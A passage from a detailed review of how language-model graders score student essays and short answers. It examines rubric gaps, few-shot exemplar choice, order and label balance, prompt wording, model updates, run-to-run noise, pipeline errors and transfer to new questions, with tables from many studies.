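| Marking | Average mark | Standard deviation | Average error | Spearman's ρ |
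|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 66.3 | 6.1 | | |
| Models, no guidance | 52.4 | 11.0 | 13.4 | .09 |
| Models, guidance | 53.6 | 9.8 | 12.9 | −.04 |
| Models, guidance and exemplars | 64.0 | 4.3 | 3.2 | .03 |

The guidance describes what a good essay might contain, but it made little difference to the marks. The exemplars show which part of the 100-point scale people use. A model that has been giving marks in the low fifties can use them to raise its marks to the sixties without judging the essays any better.

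An error of 3.2 points is less impressive than it looks next to the 6.84 points between two people, because the models' marks were compared with the average of five people, and averages vary much less than individual marks. The published figures imply that these averages had a standard deviation of about 3 points. A marker who gave every script the same mark, the overall human average, would therefore miss by about 2.4 points, which is better than any of the models did with exemplars.

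This explanation of how the exemplars worked is also an inference. Shuffling the marks among the five exemplars would test it. If the models' average still moved as far towards the human average, the models would be using the marks without relating them to the quality of the answers. The experiment would also have had trouble detecting an improvement in the models' ranking, because the human ranking was so unreliable. In the biology study, where the experts agreed closely, extra exemplars did reduce GPT-4o's errors on individual criteria.

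### Rubrics with missing rules

Frohn and colleagues tested the rubric by giving the models three versions of each prompt: the question alone, the question with scoring criteria, and the question with criteria and example answers. Adding criteria improved agreement with the human judges, but adding examples did not always improve it further. For some questions, the models did very well without criteria, presumably because the question itself made clear what a correct answer was.

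Pathak and colleagues describe a rubric with a missing rule. One quantum computing question was worth three marks and required a diagram of a rotation. The original rubric gave one mark for a "correct diagram with all symbols explained" and two for a detailed mathematical description, but it had no rule for dividing the marks when an answer was incomplete. One student drew a circuit instead of the rotation and described the method only in general terms. GPT-5.5 gave this answer 2 marks, while the official score was 0.5.

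The researchers then replaced the rubric with five specific requirements, each worth half a mark or one mark. Across 40 responses, the average error fell from 1.1 to 0.4 marks, and exact agreement rose from 15 to 45 percent. The researchers wrote the new rubric after studying disagreements on these responses, so the improvement might be smaller on new ones.

The researchers had less convincing evidence for another question, where they regraded only the 72 responses with large disagreements. The average error fell from 38 to 17 percent of the available marks. But some of those disagreements would probably have shrunk in any second run, because they had picked the worst results of the first.

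A third question required a graph of a thermodynamic cycle. GPT-5.5 had the correct graph in the official solution, but it often gave half a mark for "shape" to curves that bent the wrong way. Once the rubric described the curvature, it stopped doing this in the cases the researchers had identified. As with the answer in yards, the official solution did not show which differences mattered.

Human graders also agree less when a rubric lacks specific rules. Pathak and colleagues cite a study in which four instructors scored 20 physics answers. On middling answers, their agreement (intraclass correlation) was .28 with a holistic rubric and .89 with a checklist. So some of the errors that Gurin Schleifer and colleagues found on partly correct answers may come from rubrics that don't spell out when an implied point counts. Unclear rubrics can't explain all of those errors, because the two experts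 in their study agreed closely on the same answers.

### Does it help to break the rubric down?

A grader can also fail because it has to track many requirements at once. To reduce this problem, Wang and colleagues split grading into two calls to a model. The first call extracts the parts of a response that matter to the rubric and records them in fixed fields, such as whether there is a valid conclusion and how many improvements to the experiment the student suggests. The second call decides the score from this record, the rubric and the original response.

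They compared this method with a single call on three short-answer questions and one set of essays. Each cell shows QWK before and after adding the extraction step:

| Item | Components in the rubric | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 1 (a count of key points) | .68 → .74 | .70 → .66 | .09 → .06 |
| Science | 3 | .70 → .72 | .53 → .50 | .15 → .26 |
| English | 4 | .54 → .63 | .42 → .49 | .35 → .45 |
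| Essays | 5 | .25 → .34 | .43 → .58 | .14 → .19 |

The extraction step helped all three models on the English question and the essays. On the biology question, where grading is mostly counting, both Llama models did worse. GPT-4o's QWK rose, but its average error did not fall (0.188 points before, 0.198 after). QWK rose because the scores were more spread out, which increases the disagreement expected by chance.

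Wang and colleagues suggest that the counting task was too simple to benefit and that mistakes in extraction carried over into the final score. The task's simplicity can't explain the result for the smallest model, whose QWK was only .09 to begin with. An experiment measured the effect of the extra step, but the link between that effect and complex rubrics is inferred from four items that also differ in subject and length.

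An earlier result seems to point the other way. Kortemeyer, Nöhl and Onishchuk (2024), in *Grading Assistance for a Handwritten Thermodynamics Exam using Artificial Intelligence*, had GPT-4 grade 252 students' handwritten solutions. Yeadon and colleagues cite this study as evidence that very detailed rubrics can lower accuracy, but agreement with the teaching assistants was not lower with the detailed rubric. On the one problem where Kortemeyer and colleagues compared the methods, the share of variance that the human and AI scores had in common was:

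- 58 percent with a rubric of 22 separate items.
- 56 percent with one score for each of the problem's five parts.
- 43 percent with a single score for the whole problem.

With the long rubric, GPT-4 often left items out or gave more points than an item was worth, so the researchers had to repeat many runs. When asked for a single score, GPT-4 in one case scored the parts separately and then made an addition error, adding 2.5, 2.5, 1.5, 2 and 2.5 to get 11.5 instead of 11.

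Kortemeyer and colleagues recommended keeping the detailed rubric but applying it to one part of a problem at a time. A follow-up, *Assessing Confidence in AI-Assisted Grading of Physics Exams through Psychometrics* (2024), used such prompts. The original finding therefore concerns how many decisions a 2024 model could handle in one call, and newer models may handle more. On the same exam, GPT-4's scores for hand-drawn diagrams did not correlate with the human scores, but in the 2026 study GPT-5.5 graded diagrams about as accurately as calculations.

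### Length, style and general impression

A grader may also respond to features unrelated to what the question measures, which specialists call *construct-irrelevant* features. The risk is greater when a question's wrong answers look very much like right ones. In the physics study, all five models accepted 13 wrong answers, most of which were plausible numbers in the proper format. GPT-5.5 also sometimes gave partial credit for plausible symbols, tables or diagrams in work that examiners had given zero.

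Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, tested such features by experiment. Their system used GPT-5 models to identify features of an answer and a statistical model to turn them into a score from 1 to 5. The test presents students with a workplace or study conflict and asks how they would respond. The researchers altered 545 answers in various ways and scored them again:

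| Change to the answers | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 3.11 |
| Repeating the whole answer | 2.82 |
| Adding a summary of the scenario | 3.12 |
| Adding a stock phrase about being respectful | 3.28 |
| Random errors in 30 percent of characters | 2.98 |
| Pairing each answer with another question on the same skill | 2.38 |
| Pairing each answer with a question on a different skill | 1.69 |

Padding did not raise scores, although repeating the text raised another system's scores by 0.93 points on a six-point scale in an earlier study. The stock phrase had a small effect. The random errors made the text barely legible to a person but hardly affected the scores.

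The off-topic answers lost marks, but answers about the right skill kept some credit even when they addressed a different question. A similar grader could be too generous on a question where students give sensible general advice but miss the point. These results cover one system, and both researchers work for the company that runs the test.

Style can also affect models and people differently. In a study by Yeadon and colleagues, human markers gave essays by people an average of 66.2 and essays by AI an average of 66.4, but the models marked the AI essays lower in nearly all conditions. The researchers did not establish which features of the writing caused this.

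A model that forms one general impression of an answer may not judge each criterion separately. Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026), in *Inside the Scorer*, looked for this inside 25 small open models as they scored English writing by students in Taiwan. They used another model to make good essays worse on one criterion at a time, such as grammar. They compared the scoring models' internal activity on the good and worsened versions to find a pattern for each criterion, then added these patterns to a model's activity while it was scoring.

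Adding the grammar pattern raised the score of an essay with bad grammar, but so did adding the vocabulary pattern. Averaged over all the criteria, matching the pattern to the criterion made a difference of only 0.0074 points, less than 2 percent of the total effect. The pattern for spelling and punctuation had the strongest general effect.

These were base models, which aren't trained to follow instructions, and their scores agreed only modestly with human ones, so the result may not apply to GPT-5 or Claude. But GPT-4 showed a similar tendency in the thermodynamics study, where its scores on the 22 rubric items were much more closely related to each other than the teaching assistants' scores were. An item with several independent criteria would be hard for such a grader, especially if students often meet some criteria and miss others.

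### When a correct answer earns no credit

A model's knowledge of a subject helps it recognise correct answers, but a rubric may give credit for something narrower. Here is an invented example. A graph shows the oxygen in a lake falling from 9 to 3 milligrams per litre between May and August, and students must use it to explain why the fish died. The rubric gives one point for an explanation that mentions the fall in oxygen and quotes two readings from the graph. One student writes:

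> Warm water holds less oxygen, so when the lake heated up in summer the fish could not get enough.

The science is correct, but the answer gets no point because it contains no readings from the graph. The question tests whether students can use the graph as evidence, and this student could have written the same answer without looking at it.

Suppose 40 of 100 students give a correct explanation with two readings, 30 give a correct explanation without them, and 30 are wrong. If the teacher requires the readings, a grader that gives a point for any correct explanation agrees with the teacher on 70 answers. Chance agreement is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.46, so kappa is (0.70 − 0.46) / (1 − 0.46) = 0.44. If a second question about the lake requires only a correct explanation, the same grader could score all 100 answers correctly and have a kappa of 1. The difference comes from the rubrics, since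 the grader's knowledge of lakes is equally good on both questions.

A well-informed model might also mark too strictly when a rubric for younger students accepts a simplification that an expert would call wrong.

Researchers have tested this kind of conflict mainly with factual questions. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) gave grading models new reference answers in place of the originals. The models often failed to apply a new reference that contradicted what they had learned in training. When the new reference agreed with what they had learned, they applied it almost as accurately as the original, so they could follow the grading procedure and the conflict caused the failures. In a hand check of 50 examples, *Task Matters* (2025) also found that GPT-4o leaned towards its own knowledge when that conflicted with the reference answer.

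The physics models, by contrast, often followed false solutions, possibly because many of those questions require a calculation, while the answer to a factual question may have appeared many times in a model's training data. The strict marking instructions could also have contributed to the difference. No experiment has compared these explanations on the same questions.

Models that know more about a subject could do worse on items with narrow or unusual rules if stronger knowledge makes them rely on it more. *Task Matters* raises this possibility for GPT-5.2, whose performance suffered most when the supplied text contradicted what it knew, but that evidence doesn't come from students' answers. To test the idea on the lake question, someone could have several models grade the same responses with and without the requirement for readings, and check whether the models that know more biology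 are less likely to withhold the point.

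## Why can one prompt design work on one question and fail on the next?

A few-shot prompt gives the model a rubric and a few scored responses, and the model has to infer from them the minimum an answer needs to earn credit. Using different scored responses can change the minimum it infers, even if a teacher has scored them all correctly.

### A few exemplars can fit more than one rule

Here is an invented example. Students explain why sweating cools the body, and one criterion requires them to state that evaporating sweat takes heat from the body. Two random draws of exemplars come out like this:

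| Score | First draw | Second draw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sweat evaporates, and evaporating takes heat from your body. | The water turns to vapour and takes heat out of your skin. |
| 1 | The water evaporates and carries your body heat away. | Drying off uses up heat from your body. |
| 0 | Sweat is cold, so it cools you. | Sweat evaporates off your skin and that cools you down. |
| 0 | Sweating gets rid of toxins. | It evaporates, so your temperature drops. |

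A new student writes, "When sweat evaporates you get cooler." The scored answers in the first draw fit the teacher's rule, but they also fit a looser rule that any mention of evaporation earns the point. A model that adopts the looser rule gives this student credit. The second draw excludes that rule, because two of its answers mention evaporation and scored 0. But "evaporates" appears only in answers without credit, so a model might treat the word as a reason to withhold the point. The wording of the criterion helps, but it doesn't settle whether "you get cooler" implies a loss of heat.

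The second draw is more useful because it contains near misses. How often a random draw contains one depends on the item. Suppose a fifth of the answers that fail a criterion are near misses, and the prompt includes five answers without credit, as in the biology study. There is a 33 percent chance (0.8⁵) that none of the five is a near miss. In a rubric with ten such criteria, about three of the ten prompts would have no near miss. If near misses made up 60 percent of the failing answers, only 1 percent of draws would have none. If they made up 2 percent, most draws would have none, but few students would be affected. The design is therefore riskiest on items where near misses are common enough to affect many students but rare enough that random draws often leave them out.

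*Optimizing In-Context Demonstrations for LLM-based Automated Grading* (Chu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether near misses help. GPT-4o-mini scored 314 school physics answers on 11 yes-or-no criteria, with the same rubric and different ways of choosing exemplars. Accuracy was 75 percent with randomly chosen exemplars, 78 percent with the scored answers most similar to each new response, and 92 percent with the paper's own method. That method searched for pairs of similar answers with different scores and added an explanation of why each answer deserved its score and not the next one up or down.

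The pairs account for only part of that gain. The paper reports that a rival method, which also searched for good exemplars but not for such pairs, scored 90 percent, yet it also gives that method's error rate as 19 percent. Both figures can't be right for yes-or-no scores, so the advantage over the rival was either 2 or 11 points. The search also has to start again for every question, because a near miss on one is little help to the model in grading the next.

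### Label balance and order

Researchers knew about both effects before language models were commonly used as graders. In 2021, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues showed that GPT-3 tended to choose whichever label was most frequent among the examples in its prompt. In 2022, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues found that changing only the order of the examples could change accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

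*Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) looked for the first effect in a grader. Llama 3.1 8B accepted or rejected the same 200 answers to questions about videos, each time with a different set of four exemplars. Two people had judged the same answers, with another model settling their disagreements, and 56.5 percent were accepted.

| Exemplars accepted and rejected | Answers accepted | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected |
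|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 58.0% | 33 | 30 |
| 2 and 2 | 55.5% | 40 | 42 |
| 2 and 2, another draw | 55.0% | 33 | 36 |
| 3 and 1 | 86.0% | 66 | 7 |

When most of the exemplars were accepted answers, the grader became far too generous, but when most were rejected answers, it did not become too strict. A second set of 200 answers gave the same pattern. Ahmad and colleagues think the model already tended to accept answers, so the mostly accepted exemplars strengthened that tendency, while the mostly rejected ones only cancelled it. They did not measure this directly.

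With the first balanced set, the grader's acceptance rate was almost exactly right, but it made 82 errors, more than the generous grader's 73. Balancing the labels corrected the grader's severity here without making its individual decisions reliable.

The result comes from one small model and a single set of mostly accepted exemplars, which also had a different mix of question types. Human graders accepted more than half of the answers, so a balanced prompt happened to resemble the real mix of accepted and rejected answers. It's unknown whether a balanced prompt would be neutral on an item where one student in ten earns credit. The biology study used balanced exemplars on both items, so skewed labels can't explain why Claude graded the anaemia item generously.

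For order, the best recent evidence comes from sentiment ratings, not grading. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, gave ten models 25 examples and had them rate 200 sentences from film reviews on a five-point scale. They then rearranged the examples or moved some or all of them after the sentence. The table shows the share of sentences whose rating changed in at least one arrangement, for five of the models:

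| Model | Examples reordered | Examples moved | Same prompt run twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.0% | 13.5% | 4.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.0% | 32.5% | 5.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.0% | 61.5% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 30.5% | 34.0% | 16.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.0% | 39.4% | 6.0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 26 points of accuracy when all the examples came after the sentence. The last column is only a rough baseline for the others, because it compares two runs with more randomness, while the other columns compare three or four arrangements and so are more likely to show a change.

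The same problem may occur in school marking. *Evaluating Austrian A-Level German Essays with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that very good or very bad reference essays pulled the marks towards those of the most recent reference essays. A fixed set of one perfect, one average and one failed essay worked better.

### Which part of the wording matters?

Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues, in *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific* (2026), took marking prompts apart. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash marked 153 psychology essays from three British universities, without exemplars, while the researchers varied three elements of the prompt:

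- The rubric: none, a summary of the grade boundaries, or the full text.
- Information about marks: none, the usual distribution, or the distribution plus a warning that language models bunch their marks together.
- The procedure: give a mark directly, judge three aspects of the essay first, or choose a grade band first and then a mark within it.

All combinations together make 27 prompts per model. The researchers calculated the root mean square error for each prompt, then asked how much of the variation between a model's 27 results came from each element. A dash means that they could not detect an effect:

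| Element | Claude | GPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric | – | – | 57% |
| Information about marks | 24% | – | – |
| Procedure | 32% | 35% | – |

Gemini's dependence on the rubric is the clearest result, with a confidence interval of 29 to 78 percent. The other results are less certain. Claude's estimate is 24 percent, with an interval of 3 to 48 percent. If an effect is detectable in one model and just short of detectable in another, that doesn't show that the models differ.

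Corsi and colleagues also report that the best prompt differed between universities, but that finding is weak. At one university, the best combination of prompt and model had an error of 5.84 marks and the worst had 10.94, while giving every essay the average mark would have produced an error of 6.95. The best combination used Gemini and the worst used Claude, so the gap can't be attributed to the prompt alone. There were also only 27 essays, of which the best combination put 20 (74.1 percent) in the right grade band. With so few essays, an error of 7 marks has a standard error of about one mark.

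In *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) found that the best prompts for individual universities were too unstable to use, so they chose one prompt per model using all 153 essays. Gemini's new prompt contained no rubric and differed in all three elements from the one that had performed best at the first university.

The researchers then tested the three chosen prompts on 608 other assignments. GPT had the highest QWK of the three models at Cambridge (.609) and the lowest at Manchester Metropolitan, where Claude was ahead and no method exceeded .345. The models' ranking therefore still differed between universities on new work. It remains unclear which prompt wording suits which university.

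Sunkavalli's essay study included a purer test of wording. Sunkavalli rewrote the rubric in different words, had eleven models score some of the essays again, and checked whether they kept their order from mildest to harshest. The measure was Kendall's tau, which counts pairs of models:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Eleven models make 55 pairs. Tau was .89 for the Portuguese essays, meaning 3 pairs switched order, and .56 for the English ones, meaning 12 did. Sunkavalli had set a minimum of .8 beforehand, so the order held only for the Portuguese essays.

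The English failure may be partly due to how close together the models' marks were. The test appears to have used the first set of essays, where eight of the eleven models originally marked between 21 and 27 percent of the scale below the humans. Small shifts can reorder models that close together. The paraphrase made the order of similar models unreliable, but it didn't remove the large differences. The gap between the mildest and the harshest model shrank only from 33 to 26 percent of the scale.

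### The same prompt with another model

A prompt that someone has tuned on one model can make that model look better than it is by comparison. Wang, Zhou and colleagues chose the most accurate prompt set-up for Qwen3-8B and used it unchanged with three other small models. The table shows how much more or less accurate each was than Qwen, in percentage points:

| Model | Standard prompt | Prompt tuned on Qwen |
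|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-12B | +11.4 | −2.3 |
| Granite-4-8B | +9.1 | −9.6 |
| Ministral-3-8B | +0.9 | −7.1 |

Qwen was the least accurate of the four models with the standard prompt and the most accurate with its own prompt. The tasks included rating sentiment and spotting offensive posts, so the size of the effect may differ in grading. But the biology study's comparison has the same weakness as the standard-prompt comparison, because its prompts came from work with GPT-4o.

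An update to a model is also a change of grader. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the same 977 Brazilian essays with the same prompt. Marks are out of 1,000:

| Update | Change in average mark | QWK before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | .32, .36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | .36, .25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | .36, .35 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | .18, .33 |
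| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | .38, .38 |

All five changes were larger than chance would produce. They did not all go in the same direction, as one update of Claude Sonnet made it milder and the next made it much harsher. The second update hardly affected how well the model ranked the essays, and its correlation with the human marks went from .51 to .53. But a school that switched versions between two year groups would have seen marks fall by 133 points with no change in the students' writing. The models ran on Amazon's servers, so some of the shifts could come from the surrounding software.

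### What averaging removes and what it leaves

Averaging several runs of a grader reduces the random variation between them but leaves its consistent errors in place. For k runs:

expected squared error = (stable error)² + run-to-run variance / k

In Sunkavalli's study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a root mean square error of 243 points after averaging three runs. The run-to-run variance averaged 1,877 across the models. If Sonnet's own variance was typical, random variation accounts for about 626 of its mean squared error of 59,049, and its root mean square error would be about 246 points with one run and 242 with an unlimited number.

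Much of the random variation came from temperature, a setting that controls how much a model varies its output. Lowering it from 0.7 to 0 removed between 38 and 100 percent of the variation, depending on the model, but changed average severity by no more than 9 points out of 1,000. A grader at temperature 0 can therefore be consistent and still too harsh, as Sonnet 4.6 was by an average of 189 points.

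Consistency isn't a good guide to accuracy when comparing models either. In the multi-model study of short science answers, Zhao and Li found that DeepSeek gave exactly the same score on 72 percent of repeated gradings, Qianwen on 41 percent and GPT on 36 percent. Yet GPT was slightly better than DeepSeek at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. GPT's repeated scores differed by only 0.24 points on average on the four-point scale, little more than the smallest possible step of 0.2, so its reliability could be .977 even though most repeats didn't match exactly.

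The three models largely shared their stable errors. At the fixed pass mark, GPT misjudged 154 of the 996 answers, DeepSeek 159 and Qianwen 169. If their errors had been independent, all three would have misjudged the same answer in about 4 cases, but they did so in 89. Some of the official labels on those 89 answers may be wrong, since nobody marked the answers again for the study. More runs or averaging the three models' scores would not have brought the scores closer to those labels.

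Repeated votes from one model have the same limit. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) had the small model Qwen3-1.7B choose the better of two responses. Its accuracy rose only from 46.3 percent with one vote to 48.2 percent with five, because the votes were usually wrong on the same pairs.

### Faults that look like poor judgement

Some failures have nothing to do with how the model reads an answer. A program may fail to find the score in the model's output and record a default, swap the meaning of 0 and 1, or attach scores to the wrong students. A table of errors for each criterion often gives these away. In this invented example, 60 of 100 students met a criterion and 40 did not:

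| What happened | Credit given to the 60 who met it | Credit given to the 40 who did not | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader works normally | 54 | 5 | .77 |
| A third of outputs unreadable, recorded as 0 | 36 | 3 | .48 |
| Labels reversed | 6 | 35 | −.72 |
| Scores attached to the wrong students | 35 | 24 | −.02 |
| Grader always gives credit | 60 | 40 | .00 |

The results in the second row could be mistaken for those of an overly strict grader, and only the raw outputs would show that the model had often given credit. Reversed labels produce agreement far below chance, which poor judgement rarely does. The last two rows have almost the same kappa but different causes. When scores are matched to the wrong students, both groups receive credit at the same middling rate (59 percent here), while a stuck grader gives credit to everybody or nobody.

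If a grader reads a three-level scale backwards, its middle scores are unaffected, but its top and bottom scores are off by two levels. This is an easy mistake where a low number is the best mark, as in Austrian schools. Wang, Zhou and colleagues tested something similar by swapping what the numbers on their scale meant. When the prompt didn't describe the scale, the share of ratings that changed rose by 49 percentage points.

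Default scores can also distort published results. In an experiment by Yang, Hou and Yang, two models debated which of two responses was better, and the program recorded "A" whenever it couldn't read a model's first verdict. Some pairs of models improved by about 30 percentage points between the first verdict and the last. The researchers hadn't kept the raw outputs, so they couldn't tell how much of the gain came from debate and how much came from the program reading a model's last verdict after failing to read its first. They acknowledge this and advise others to log every output and every use of a default.

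Nearly stuck models occur in practice too. *Bias and Reliability in Learning-Style Inference from Student–AI Dialogues* (2026) had GPT-4o sort students into two learning styles from their conversations with an AI. With exemplars in the prompt, it recognised 112 of 114 students of one type and none of the 39 of the other, yet it was right 73 percent of the time overall.

Error counts also narrow down the possible causes of Claude's failure on the anaemia item. If a criterion's labels had been reversed, every perfect answer would have lost one point. Perfect answers lost only about two points on average, so reversed labels can explain the errors on at most two of the ten criteria. Unreadable outputs could explain part of the unearned credit if they were recorded as 1 by default, but not if they were recorded as 0.

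### Which rerun separates the causes?

Testing most of these causes requires a rerun in which only one thing changes. This is hard with exemplars because drawing a new set normally changes their order too. *Order Matters* (2025) describes a way to separate the two effects. To test the choice of exemplars, the researcher draws several sets and sorts each by the same rule, for example by label and then alphabetically. To test order, the researcher shuffles a single set.

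Changing one thing at a time will miss a wording that harms only one model. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial with artificial data, therefore has each of three models score 120 answers with each of four versions of a rubric, and repeats every combination five times, which makes 7,200 scores. A researcher can use these scores to calculate how much variation comes from the model, the wording, the run and each combination of them. The researcher still has to compare them with human scores to catch errors that all the models share.

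| Cause | Sign in the data | Rerun or check that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of exemplars | Errors concentrate on one kind of near miss, and other draws give other results | Several new draws, all sorted by the same rule |
| Order of exemplars | Scores lean towards the last exemplars | The same exemplars, shuffled several times |
| Label balance | Nearly all errors go in one direction | Different ratios of labels, with several draws for each |
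| Wording | Scores change between versions that mean the same to people | Two or three paraphrases with the same exemplars |
| Prompt tuned on another model | Each model does best with its own prompt | Both models with both prompts |
| New model version | Average score jumps on a particular date | Old and new versions on the same responses |
| Run-to-run noise | The same response gets different scores | The identical prompt several times, then at temperature 0 |
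| Stable misreading of a criterion | The same wrong score on every run | A rewritten criterion, tested on new responses |
| Unreadable output | Too many default scores | No new calls: read the stored outputs again |
| Reversed labels | Agreement far below chance, with top and bottom scores swapped | No new calls: swap the labels back and recalculate |
| Scores attached to the wrong responses | Good and bad answers get credit at the same rate | No new calls: match scores and responses again by their identifiers |

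## How much accuracy is lost on questions the grader was not tuned on?

On the German answers in the ALICE dataset, fine-tuned graders that scored overall performance usually had a QWK .07 to .16 lower on new questions than on new answers to questions they were tuned on. Graders that scored particular concepts and skills typically lost more, around .2. Losses can be much larger when the new questions come from another dataset, with a different language or score scale.

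### Three tests of transfer

The usual way of testing this goes back to SemEval-2013 Task 7, a contest in grading students' answers organised by Myroslava Dzikovska and colleagues. It used two datasets. Beetle has 56 questions about electricity and circuits, and SciEntsBank has 197 questions from several sciences. The systems trained on some of the answers and then faced up to three tests:

- **New answers** to questions from the training data. The grader has to recognise new ways of saying things it has already seen scored.
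- **New questions** in a familiar subject. The vocabulary is partly familiar, but what earns credit is new.
- **New subjects**, where both are new.

Researchers still use these tests. Sun, Gombert and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Spans are Label Representations*, used a version of SciEntsBank with 4,969 training answers and 540, 733 and 4,562 answers for the three tests. They fine-tuned the small model Llama 3.2 3B in several ways and measured macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for each score level:

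| Method | New questions | New subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Choose from a fixed set of labels | .708 | .678 |
| Compare the answer with each rubric level separately | .713 | .723 |
| Read all the rubric levels at once (best variant) | .725 | .718 |

New subjects were barely harder to grade than new questions. This may be because the subjects were similar. All are sciences with the same three score levels, and a language model wrote all the rubrics for this dataset, so they probably share a style. A change of subject may matter less than a change in the kind of rubric, as Sunkavalli's results on Brazilian and English essays also suggest.

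### The BEA 2026 shared task

The largest recent contest of this kind was on grading answers in German. *Report on the BEA 2026 Shared Task on Rubric-based Short Answer Scoring* (Gombert, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes four tracks. Two tested new answers to known questions and two tested new questions, each with either two or three score levels. The dataset has about 13,000 answers to 117 questions. Netresearch, a company whose researchers took part, reports 7,899 labelled answers to 78 questions in its blog post *When AI Grading Should Hold Back*. These are presumably the part of the dataset that teams could train on.

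Teams could use any method. These are the results of three of them:

| Team | Main method | New answers | New questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| IWM-DKM | Several fine-tuned Qwen models that vote | 1st | 1st |
| WSE Research | Fine-tuned Qwen models, with similar scored answers as exemplars | 2nd or 3rd | 2nd or 3rd |
| RETUYT-INCO | Grading prompts written by a model, among other methods | QWK .674 (4th of 9) | QWK .490 (4th of 8) |

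The QWKs in the last row are for two score levels and come from *RETUYT-INCO at BEA 2026 Shared Task 2* (Sastre, Remersaro and colleagues, 2026). With three levels, the team reached .729 on new answers, but comparing that figure with .490 would overstate the loss because QWK depends on the scale.

The team's loss of .184 was probably not unusual. The team came fourth on both two-level tracks, and if it had lost much more than its rivals, it would normally have dropped in the ranking. The fourth-best score was .674 on known questions and .490 on new ones, so at least five of the eight teams scored .490 or less on new questions. But the placings don't show how much the leaders lost. According to Netresearch, WSE Research finished between .006 and .017 behind the winner on every track, so the two leading approaches scored about the same as each other on both known and new questions.

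The method Sastre and colleagues used may also explain part of their loss in accuracy. They had a model write a custom grading prompt from scored answers in the training data, and a new question has no scored answers to learn from.

The winning team, from the German research institute IWM, fine-tuned its models, rewrote the rubrics as checklists and decision trees, and added background knowledge. IWM's *AI grades student answers* (2026) reports that the team placed first on both known and new questions. The team's approach trains a model to apply a rubric, which the model can do for any question that has one.

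In *ASLAN at BEA 2026 Shared Task 2*, Bexte, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on the tracks with known questions, including scorers trained on a single question, generic scorers trained on many, and language models prompted with the rubric. Similarity-based scorers, which give a new answer the score of the human-scored answers it most resembles, did best. For the tracks with new questions, the team relied mainly on zero-shot language models, although these had done worse than the similarity-based scorers on known questions. A new question has no scored answers for a similarity-based scorer to use.

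Gombert and colleagues conclude that language models adapted to the task did best on every track, and that new questions remain "a central challenge".

### Did prompted graders lose less than fine-tuned ones?

The ALICE dataset, a later and larger version of the contest data, allows a closer look at the losses. It has a different split, so its figures aren't comparable with the contest's. The table gives QWK for a Llama 3.2 3B that Sun and colleagues fine-tuned on 90 questions, first on new answers to those questions and then on the 22 questions they had set aside. The last column is for zero-shot GPT-5-mini:

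| Score and method | Llama, new answers | Llama, new questions | Loss | GPT-5-mini, new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall level, fixed labels | .780 | .662 | .118 | .670 |
| Overall level, matched to rubric | .777 | .696 | .081 | .670 |
| Concepts, matched to rubric | .833 | .646 | .187 | .704 |
| Skills, matched to rubric | .691 | .560 | .131 | .334 |

The two methods for assigning overall levels were equally accurate on familiar questions, but the one that matched answers to the rubric lost less accuracy on new ones. The other, a fixed-label grader, compared each answer with the sample solution and did not use the rubric, so it had to learn the boundaries between levels from the scored answers.

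The concept scores were the grader's most accurate scores on new answers to familiar questions, but on new questions they lost the most accuracy and fell below the overall levels. A school that had tested the grader only on familiar questions would have missed this drop and trusted the concept scores most.

It is hard to tell whether prompted graders lost less accuracy, because Sun and colleagues tested them only on the new questions. In principle, if nobody tuned a zero-shot grader's prompt on these questions, any difference in its accuracy between the known and new questions would show that the new ones were easier or harder to grade. That comparison would be useful here because the two sets cover different mixes of subjects. Mathematics rises from 6 percent of the new answers to known questions to 16 percent of the answers to new questions, while physics falls from 29 to 15 percent. Some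 of the losses in the table may therefore come from the mix of questions.

In final accuracy on new questions, GPT-5-mini came close to the fine-tuned model on overall levels, beat it on concepts and did much worse on skills. The gaps on concepts and skills were smaller in macro-F1, where GPT-5-mini led by only .02 on concepts (.599 against .578) and trailed by .055 on skills rather than .226. Fine-tuning on other questions therefore seems to have helped with some scores and not others, but the comparison involves two different models, so it doesn't isolate the effect of training.

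### When the exemplars come from another dataset

A few-shot grader does have something to lose on a new question, because its exemplars come from particular items. Seuti and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *S-GRADES*, combined 14 datasets of essays and short answers and tested what happens when the exemplars come from the wrong one. They gave three models five exemplars from one dataset and had them grade responses from another. The table shows the percentage change in QWK compared with exemplars from the right dataset:

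| Exemplars from | Responses graded | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 essays | ASAP essays | −5.3 | +9.4 | −96.2 |
| ASAP-SAS short answers | Short English writing tasks from China | −13.4 | −9.0 | −17.0 |
| Short English writing tasks from China | ASAP essays | −2.8 | +12.5 | −95.5 |
| ASAP essays | Short-answer datasets | −13.2 | −75.5 | −47.2 |

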